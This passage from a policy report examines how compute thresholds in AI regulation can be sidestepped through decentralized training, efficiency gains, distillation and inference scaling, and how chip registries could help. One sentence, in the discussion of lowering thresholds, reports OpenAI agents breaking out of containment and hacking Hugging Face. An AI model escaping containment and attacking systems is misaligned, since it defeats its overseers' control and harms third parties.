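Low-communication training makes the exchanges less frequent and smaller. Each group of chips starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone for many steps on its own share of the text. The groups then average their changes, apply the average to the starting copy, and begin the next round from the result. If a parameter starts at 0.50, and one group moves it to 0.54 while another moves it to 0.48, the changes are +0.04 and −0.02. Their average is +0.01, so both groups continue from 0.51.

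The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Groups trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cut the traffic by a factor of 500. Later methods also compress the changes, for instance by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round.

The main drawback is that the groups' copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and averaging several good changes doesn't always produce a good one. According to Epoch AI, going from one group to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that pattern continued up to 10,000 groups, the run would need about six times as much compute as ordinary training to produce an equally good model. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody has tested nearly that many groups.

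When training is split among a few large groups of chips, the loss in performance can be tiny. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional training over similar distances. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the average benchmark score was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. The method also lets a run continue when one group fails, and lets different generations of chips work together. These features are useful to any company with old chips around the world, so the technique will probably keep improving even if nobody wants to use it to evade a rule.

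Volunteers also face the problem that a home computer cannot hold a large model. One solution is to divide the model so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe such a system from the startup Pluralis Research, in which no participant ever has the complete model.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining. Much of the work is generating trial answers, which machines can do separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, which the startup Prime Intellect ran on more than 800 machines, generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, slow connections will be less of an obstacle.

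### The largest published runs

The largest published training run over the internet by compute appears to be Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The table compares it with two other runs and with the earlier example's 30,000 H100s running at 40% utilization.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Compute | Chips | Time on 30,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | 1.4 hours |
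| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | up to 20 groups at a time, most with 8 Nvidia B200s | 11 hours |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips | 36 minutes |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed. Each group trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model over a commercial internet connection, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama-2-70B from 2023 scored 65.6%. It did slightly worse than Llama-2-70B on some other tests, but Meta had used nearly twice as much text. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter,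 *ImportAI 449* (2026), that people would have been happy with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a little old-fashioned for 2026.

Pluralis-8B is the better example of training by volunteers with ordinary equipment. The training ran for 40 days, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer chips.

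A later project, Orion-100B, has more parameters than Covenant-72B. Cruz's *Orion-100B* calls the project the largest pretraining run over the open internet and reports about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data center. But TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the hardware was 48 A100s in five US data centers. At the 30% utilization that Cruz reports, those chips would need more than three years to perform as many operations as Covenant-72B took. Orion-100B therefore shows that very large models can be trained this way, but it is not a large run when measured by total operations, as compute thresholds do.

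All of these runs are tiny by regulators' standards. Covenant-72B's training compute was about 1/20 of the European threshold and 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. The run used about 160 B200s at any one time, equivalent to about 360 H100s. That many chips would fit in one small building and draw well under a megawatt. Satellite analysts would have trouble finding such a building, so a developer at this scale would gain little secrecy by splitting the run.

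In December 2025, however, Epoch AI found that the compute of the largest decentralized projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for leading models. The decentralized projects were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional runs and would take roughly five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. Epoch considered this technically feasible but doubted that volunteers would gather enough chips this decade.

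One of its comparisons is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak speed, the network could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, twice the European threshold. However, the same machines would do much worse at AI training, which is a very different kind of work. Another comparison is Bitcoin, whose equipment cost about $30 billion. An AI network of the same value could train a model with about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

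The gap between decentralized runs and the largest runs may also be the wrong thing to measure. Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models showed that leading models can take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a decentralized network could matter to regulators long before it matched the biggest data centers. However, Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce the amount they need. Companies with large data centers can adopt any useful technique that volunteers invent, and will still have far more chips.

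So far, the volunteer projects have recruited in public, and their organizers have published the results. The legal difficulty is deciding who should report a run that belongs to nobody in particular. Today's runs still have someone a government could ask to report them. Pluralis operated the gatekeeper that admitted each machine to its run, and in Covenant-72B a validator chose which participants' changes to include. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no project had become fully decentralized, but that some developers were aiming for it. If a run had no gatekeeper, a government would have nobody to fine and no obvious way to stop it.

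### What it would cost to pass a threshold from small sites

A more worrying case for a regulator is a single well-funded developer that deliberately uses small sites. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates strict international limits on AI, built a model to estimate the cost of training this way. In the scenario, every site is small enough to escape even the strictest proposed registration rule, the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and training can last up to two years.

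| Threshold passed | Where it comes from | Cost of hardware | Ordinary training for an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | a draft treaty from 2025 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | the EU's AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first tenfold increase in the size of a training run multiplies the cost by about 19, and the next multiplies it by more than 120. Larger runs need more sites, so more copies of the model diverge. Small sites also have little memory, which limits the size of the model, so the developer ends up training a small model on far more text than is efficient.

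As a result, the developer who spent $3.8 billion would exceed California's threshold but get a model only about as good as one trained in the ordinary way with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, though better training methods would make the new model more capable than GPT-4. In the earlier example, renting enough H100s for an ordinary run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $140 million. The two prices are not fully comparable because the evader would own the chips afterward, but Rahman's figure also leaves out buildings and staff.

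These numbers are less reliable for the larger runs. The smallest run requires little extrapolation because it is only about twice the size of Covenant-72B, while the largest is about 200 times the size. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the finding that small sites can pass the thresholds robust but acknowledges considerable uncertainty about the exact figures at the top of the range. New techniques could make such a run cheaper.

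Some of the model's assumptions favor the evader. It assumes unlimited good training text, although a run of 10^26 FLOP might need more than anyone has collected from the open web. It also assumes the developer has two years, during which someone might reveal the run. Rahman argues that six-month runs could also pass the thresholds, but a developer with a quarter of the time would have to buy several times as many chips.

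It is also unclear who would want to train this way under today's rules. A developer can already pass 10^25 FLOP with 1,000 H100s in one inconspicuous building. Using much smaller sites would make sense only if the law required small clusters to register. The research is therefore mainly a warning about strict future agreements. Breaking a 10^24 FLOP treaty limit from small sites would be cheap, while breaking a 10^26 FLOP limit would cost billions of dollars and produce a disappointing model.

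### Which countermeasures would help

Rahman rated six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and states, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | high | medium | low | yes |
| Whistleblower programs | high | low | very low | yes |
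| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Challenge inspections | medium | medium | low | yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | high | low | extreme | no |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | very low | very low | medium | no |

These are one researcher's judgments, not measurements, but the reasons behind most of them are sound. Chip tracking does well because training from small sites is inefficient, so an evader needs more chips than an ordinary developer and has to keep all of them out of the registry. Tracking is weaker for chips already in use, because a registry may never include all of them and many lack the functions that location checks require.

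The same inefficiency helps whistleblower programs, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site. A large run across hundreds of locations therefore involves many more people than one in a single data center, and any of them could report it. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate has passed, would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules, and Rahman wants a parallel program for unauthorized training. Whistleblower programs are rated low against states because a foreign government's staff are hard to reach and may face severe punishment for talking.

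The most original proposal is a memory limit. Existing and proposed rules define a large cluster by its speed alone, but the size of the model a site can hold depends on its memory. Rahman would require a cluster to register if it exceeded a limit on either speed or memory. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more. The extra cost would not stop a rich company or a state, so the larger number of sites probably matters more, since each one is another place where the run could be discovered through a registry or exposed by an employee. Ordinary workstations and small servers would stay below the limit.

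Inspectors who find one site may learn where the others are, but the training run can continue without that site, so they would do better to visit all the suspected sites at once.

The body of the paper describes bandwidth caps as likely to be ineffective, but the table rates them highly against private groups. Slower connections would make this kind of training much more expensive. But because a government could not check every customer with a fast connection, it would have to cut everyone's internet speed far below what households have today, which is reason enough to reject the idea.

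Monitoring traffic across the whole internet fails to find unknown training sites because encryption hides the contents of most traffic and low-communication training sends too little data to stand out. This problem does not apply to a cloud provider that meters the traffic of one large cluster.

Financial investigators can also look for the hardware purchases. A private company that bought $3.8 billion of AI hardware would be easy to notice in a market economy, even if it split the order. But an order for $1.6 million looks like any other purchase by a university or a medium-sized business. A treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore depend much more heavily on the chip registry than a limit of 10^26.

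## Efficient models and inference scaling

A regulator could know the exact size of every training run and still overlook a capable model. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, so an ability that requires a reportable training run in 2026 may require only a run too small to report in 2028. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by using more compute on each problem, and training totals don't include that compute.

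### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Better methods, such as improved model designs and cleaner training text, let developers train an equally good model with less compute. To measure this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first built a common scale of ability, because leading models soon get nearly full marks on any single test. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests, or benchmarks, and fitted an equation:

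score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A second equation relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but not in method. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, every year.

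At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 FLOP after ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.3 years. A developer who now needs 30,000 H100s for 96 days could then do the job in the same time with 3,000. Those would draw 3 to 4 megawatts, less than the 10 megawatts at which Clymer's satellite classifier worked. After another 1.3 years, 300 chips would be enough.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Across the three Llama families, the estimates range from no gain at all to 50-fold a year, mostly because the families give different values of k. The method also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large runs, which the available data could not test. Other ways of measuring give quite different answers:

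| Yearly fall in compute | What the estimate measures | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | pretraining only, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | the most capable models (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years |
| 9-fold | the models with the best methods (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 years |
| 16-fold | catching up with an existing model, low estimate | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | catching up with an existing model, high estimate | 0.6 years |

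The last two rows come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers made up for poor methods with a lot of compute. The commenter expected the rate without those models to be close to earlier estimates.

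The objection is a good one for measuring scientific progress, but it matters less for a compute threshold. If a government bases its threshold on the first model with a dangerous ability, and that model was wasteful, later developers will sooner be able to reach the same ability with less compute than the threshold. However, some recent models do well partly because they use more compute when answering, so a fall in training compute can overstate the fall in total compute.

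Anthropic has trained Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that the problem has already arrived. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress with most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Efficiency studies rely on such estimates, so if researchers overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, the true yearly efficiency gain is larger than they found. IT之家 reported that McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

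### Models trained on another model's outputs

Distillation is a faster way to train an efficient model, because the "student" model can imitate the good answers of a stronger "teacher" instead of learning everything from ordinary text.

Suppose the teacher has 1 trillion parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. It writes 5 trillion tokens, and a student with 20 billion parameters trains on them. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. But the teacher performs two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so writing the text takes 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times as much as the student's training. The student's total could therefore be any of three numbers:

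| What counts toward the total | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 10^23 |
| Training the student and writing its text | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| All of this and training the teacher | 1.1 × 10^26 |

The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would put this student model just above the European threshold. But if the developer bought the text from another company, it might not know how large the teacher model was, and then it could not calculate the second number.

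Distillation can also take much less compute. A developer can start from an open-weight model and train it further on a billion tokens from the teacher. Generating those tokens takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and training a 20-billion-parameter student on them takes about 10^20, both far below every proposed threshold.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a student model's training compute does not include the compute that went into its teacher. The sixfold figure therefore omits one of the main ways small models gain abilities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that distillation into ever-better "mini" models explains most of the roughly threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models.

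A student model still needs a teacher model and usually remains somewhat weaker than it, so distillation is better at spreading an existing ability than at creating a new one. A customer who buys a billion tokens from the teacher's owner looks like any other business, though the owner may notice one who buys trillions.

### Gains after pretraining

A model can improve a great deal after pretraining, mainly through reinforcement learning. Some of the best public evidence comes from an exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic about how to slow down AI development. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's record and a critique. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the loss of several models beside their scores on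 a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 140 |

GPT-4o and o1 were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3.

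Heim and Koessler's advice to leave later training out of a model's compute total was reasonable in 2024, when later training usually took little compute. But a rule that followed this advice today would probably give GPT-4o and o1 nearly the same figure. Counting reinforcement learning would separate them, though nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

### Does the frontier stay visible?

Efficiency also helps the companies with the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how efficiency lets more developers afford a given ability, but also lets each developer get a better model for the same money. The largest investors therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and can keep their lead while older abilities spread.

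Ho and colleagues' second equation shows how large the lead might be. Suppose a leading company trains with 10^27 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and both use the same methods. Better methods raise b equally for both, so the gap stays at 0.168 × ln 100 = 0.77 units of capability. Leading models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, which puts the follower about 17 months behind. Even if it never got more chips, the follower would reach the leader's present level in 2.6 years through better methods alone. A regulator would have that long to study a new ability at a company it already knows and to prepare defenses before the follower gains the same ability.

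Leaders may also discover better methods first, because research on algorithms takes compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so software can't advance quickly without it. Kaplan similarly calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

I expect the leading companies to remain visible to regulators because they own or rent so many chips, but their best models may not. A company with a million chips can train a leading model with less than 10^26 FLOP and use the rest of its compute for experiments and customers. The regulator would then know which company to watch, but could not tell from the size of the training run that the model was a leading one.

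The argument is also not reassuring for anyone planning a long pause. On LessWrong, backslashN considered what the Claude figures mean for Plan A, a proposal that would make algorithmic advances public. The plan assumes that monitors would cover every cluster large enough to exploit these advances. If much smaller clusters are enough, publishing the advances helps people who aren't monitored. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, was less alarmed. If Anthropic's strongest model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Those numbers are guesses, and if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the requirement would fall to 10^25 FLOP in about another 15 months.

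### More compute for each answer

Developers can also improve results without changing the model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers began to use more inference compute, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, it is unclear from the data how much each contributed. Progress did not speed up on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because recent models benefit from more attempts and outside tools, but Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks.

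The simplest way to use more inference compute is to have the model reason for longer. A model with 200 billion parameters performs about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. A 500-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much.

Another way to use more compute at inference is to let the model try a problem many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would then have a 63% chance of solving it in 100 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain is usually smaller. The user must also be able to recognize the right answer. This is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or for an attack that either gets into a system or doesn't,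 and much harder for a business plan.

An operator can also run many agents at once, each on its own part of a large job. Fifty thousand competent agents can search far more software for security flaws than one can, even though no single agent becomes smarter.

### A model that uses more compute than its training did

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so a model's total inference compute exceeds its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

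Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. The run takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the European threshold, and 10,000 H100s finish it in 28 days at 40% utilization. The company then uses the same chips to run the model. Chips often wait for data from memory when a model is generating text, so assume utilization falls to 20%. The cluster can then process 5 million tokens per second, enough for 50,000 agents at 100 tokens per second each.

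| Activity on the 10,000 H100s | Time | FLOP | Does it count as training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 28 days | 9.6 × 10^24 | yes |
| Running the model, until use equals training | 56 days | 9.6 × 10^24 | no |
| Running the model for a full year | 365 days | 6.3 × 10^25 | no |

After a year, the model has used more than six times its training compute, but it is still officially counted as a 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP model. A training threshold counts only the compute used to produce a model, so the year of inference adds nothing unless the company uses the outputs to train a model.

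The capacity to do this is growing quickly. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026), Epoch AI estimated how many AI agents all the chips sold to date could run. The total rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at this work, though Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If the company in the example expanded at that rate, it would have 230,000 agents a year later without training a new model.

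Any popular chatbot will eventually use more compute for inference than it did for training, mostly to answer everyday questions, so a large inference total is not alarming in itself. The amount of compute spent on one task matters far more, because the same total can come from a million users or one large hacking operation.

Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes inference that serves users from inference that developers use to train better models. A developer could let a model reason for a long time, train the next model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat. Depending on the law, some of this compute would count toward a training total. Ord argues that scaling up inference for users undermines training thresholds, but also makes stolen or freely published models less useful to people without many chips. Regulators could still look for large amounts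 of hardware, since anyone who wants to run 50,000 agents needs it.

### What cloud records and buildings would show

If the company rented its 10,000 H100s, the provider would bill it for 87.6 million chip-hours over the year. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that is enough for 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so a reporting rule based on chip-hours would probably flag the customer. But providers classify workloads mainly to find training, so the provider might clear the customer after correctly classifying this work as inference.

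Other cloud records, such as those of network traffic, might be more useful. A public chatbot exchanges small amounts of data with many users, while a company's internal agents may communicate mainly with each other and with the company's own systems. A cluster with heavy inference and few outside users would therefore be worth asking about. The explanation could well be innocent, because companies increasingly use agents for ordinary office work and programming.

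From outside, the cluster would look like a site of 10 to 13 megawatts. A capacity estimate works equally well for training and inference, so an analyst could tell that the site could run roughly 50,000 agents of this size, but not whether it is running them or what they are working on.

Inference is also much easier to spread out than training, because agents working on separate tasks don't have to synchronize their copies of the model. The company could put 100 chips in each of 100 buildings and lose almost no performance, as long as every building had enough memory for the model. Each site would draw about 0.13 megawatts, too little to stand out. A regulator would need checks on the chips themselves to find out what they run.

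### Four possible repairs

Policymakers have proposed several ways to close these gaps. They cover different things, so a government might want more than one of them.

| Repair | What it newly covers | Main cost | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower thresholds | smaller, more efficient training runs | more developers and sites to check each year | cheap distillation; inference |
| Capability tests | capable models, however little compute they took | access to models, skilled testers, compute for the tests | models that nobody submits |
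| Developer-level triggers | all models of a large company | paperwork for harmless models | small companies; secret state projects |
| Inference reporting | heavy use of finished models | trade secrets and customers' privacy | copies that other people run |

#### Lower thresholds

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic proposes, would cover many models that now fall below it. McCandlish acknowledged that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. That result is sensible, since efficient developers can otherwise build more capable models than their competitors can without reaching the FLOP threshold for reporting.

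Lowering the threshold would not work for long. To keep up with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, 2.8 × 10^24 in 2028 and 4.6 × 10^23 in 2029. The last figure is slightly less than the compute used to train Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet. Renting H100s for a run of that size costs about $640,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, so thousands of companies and universities could afford one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that enforcement gets more expensive as the number of possible violators grows.

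Erben and colleagues, cited by Ansari, instead recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically, because training runs keep growing. The AI Act lets the Commission update the threshold but has no formula for doing so automatically. No single FLOP figure can for long both keep the number of regulated models manageable and cover the capable models that small training runs can produce, because the first aim calls for a higher threshold and the second for a lower one.

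Lowering the compute threshold also won't fix every gap that people blame on it. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. McCandlish said the rules missed the incident because they relied on a compute threshold alone. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. But that reporting threshold may concern how serious an incident is, in which case changing the FLOP figure would make no difference.

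#### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do avoids having to estimate its abilities from compute. A distilled model that can design a dangerous virus would fail the test even if its training took very little compute. California may move toward such testing. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state government recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state has also passed laws to set up independent verification organizations and a register of AI auditors.

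Testers have to decide how much inference compute to allow. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt looks harmless if it gets one try and dangerous if it gets 500. Tests that allow a lot of compute are expensive, and a rich user may still spend more than the testers did. A developer can also improve a model after the test by giving it better tools or more reinforcement learning.

Another drawback of testing is that it requires at least a partly trained model, whereas a developer can calculate the FLOP of a run before it starts. Testers also need to know that the model exists, so some other rule has to determine who must submit models. Compute could still be that rule, which is close to the role Heim and Koessler gave it.

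Public benchmark scores could help find models that nobody submitted for testing, but they give only a rough warning. Ho and colleagues tried to detect sudden accelerations in simulated scores. Their method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration.

Pachocki's proposal would use pretraining loss as one of the measures. Companies would agree on limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss is easy to measure and available before reinforcement learning begins. But Kaplan objects that developers could manipulate it by changing the training mix or the evaluation format, and that a limit would push them toward reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to oaoage, every company also measures loss with its own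 code, so outsiders can compare trends but not the numbers themselves.

#### Triggers based on the developer

A law can also cover all of a company's models based on the company's size. SB 53 does this only in part, because a company has to pass 10^26 FLOP before the law covers it. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to the bill in 2025 to spare small startups. A company had to meet both conditions, so the test narrowed the law.

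A size test would cover efficient models only if meeting any one of its conditions were enough. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists several signs of size besides 10^26 FLOP, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 employees working on AI. It also has a separate requirement about the capabilities of the company's systems. Revenue and staff numbers are much easier to check than FLOP because tax authorities and investors already look at them.

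Such a rule could cover an internal model that took 10^24 FLOP, but it could also require reports on a large company's translation software. It would miss a startup of 20 people that distilled a leading model. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation. The governor's recommendations would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Those standards would formally cover the startup, but the state would then have to find and supervise many more companies.

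#### Reporting inference

The most direct way to learn about inference is to require companies to report it. A limit on total inference would make little sense because it would catch every successful chatbot. Reports on how much compute a company's own agents use, and for what, would be more informative. The compute log that Dean and Larsen propose would already contain much of this information.

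Some of this information is starting to appear voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well people oversee their AI agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and plans to let outside evaluators check the figures. California would need similar figures from every large developer if it adopted another of the governor's recommendations, a power to cap AI systems that develop their own successors.

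Detailed inference records could expose a company's research plans and its customers' private conversations. Reporting by category would protect privacy better but would leave the company to decide whether 50,000 agents were doing research or office work.

Company reports also cover only the company's own systems. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without telling the developer, and a thief can do the same with a stolen one. The cloud provider has billing records if the new user rents chips, but if the user owns them, a regulator first has to find out where they are.

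## Tracking chips and checking their location

Anyone who runs a stolen model or trains a model in a small building still needs chips. Chip tracking follows each AI chip from one of the few factories that make them to the place where its owner installs it, whereas satellite searches target buildings and cloud records cover only rented chips. Tracking combines a chip registry, which records who holds each chip and where and is updated at every transfer, with location verification, which checks whether the chip is at its recorded location. Most practical experience with either comes from efforts to stop people from smuggling American chips to China.

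### From the factory to the data center

Chip companies have long tracked chips by hand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This is expensive, open to abuse and hard to do for millions of chips. A registry would instead collect reports from several companies, and a regulator could compare those reports.

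| Stage | Who reports | What they report | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | factory | working chips from each batch | someone removed chips before the first sale |
| Packaging | packaging plant, memory supplier | finished chips, memory used | a batch went unreported |
| Sale or resale | seller and buyer | identity of each chip, new owner | chips disappeared on the way |
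| Installation | data center owner | identity of each chip, address | the chips went to another site |
| Disposal | last owner | proof of destruction | someone resold the chips as scrap |

The basic check is to subtract the chips listed in a registry from the chips that factories have made. Suppose factories have made a million chips, and the registry lists 940,000 in data centers, 35,000 in warehouses or in transit, and 10,000 destroyed by their owners. The other 15,000 are missing. If they are H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 193 days at 40% utilization, so the regulator has good reason to look for them.

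The factory count is the most reliable part because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins an AI chip's processor to its memory, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, so a regulator could check one company's figures against another's. If each chip needs five memory stacks and the suppliers sold 500,000 more stacks than the reported chips need, up to 100,000 chips may be unreported. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. They expect this to change if much simpler chips become enough for a violation, but even then a factory would be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

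Later stages depend on many more companies, so the regulator also needs spot checks. An inspector could pick chips at random from the registry and ask the owner to show them. If an owner has secretly moved 5% of its chips, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner has moved only 1%, the chance falls to 45%, and the inspector would need to sample about 300 chips to get back to 95%.

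A registry can cover small sites because it counts chips before they enter any building. A container with 100 H100s has the same cooling equipment as an ordinary shop, but its owner still had to get the chips from someone. One of the treaties that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, which fit in two servers. No satellite could enforce that threshold. A registry could in principle, although small errors would matter more. If it lost track of one chip in a thousand from a stock of 20 million, the 20,000 missing chips would be enough for more than a thousand clusters above the threshold.

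### Chips that are already out there

No such registry exists, and companies have already sold millions of chips. The best public figures come from Epoch AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's paper of July 2026, Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper gives these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, because the total is so close to Epoch's estimate of world compute in that unit.

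Many of the 4.5 million are probably in universities and small cloud companies that nobody has tried to count, so they are not a hidden stockpile. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of them and leave about a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for 33 clusters of 30,000 H100s, the size used in the earlier example.

Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch has traced 78% of the stock to an owner, but its database of data centers covers only 46% of the world's AI compute. A company that owns a million chips could move 30,000 of them to an unlisted building without changing either figure.

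A new registry would therefore have to start with declarations of existing chips, and the regulator would have to find the undeclared ones by other means. The number of undeclared chips should then fall, because every new chip would be registered at the factory and old ones would gradually break down. But better training methods make the remaining undeclared chips more useful.

### How chips get to China

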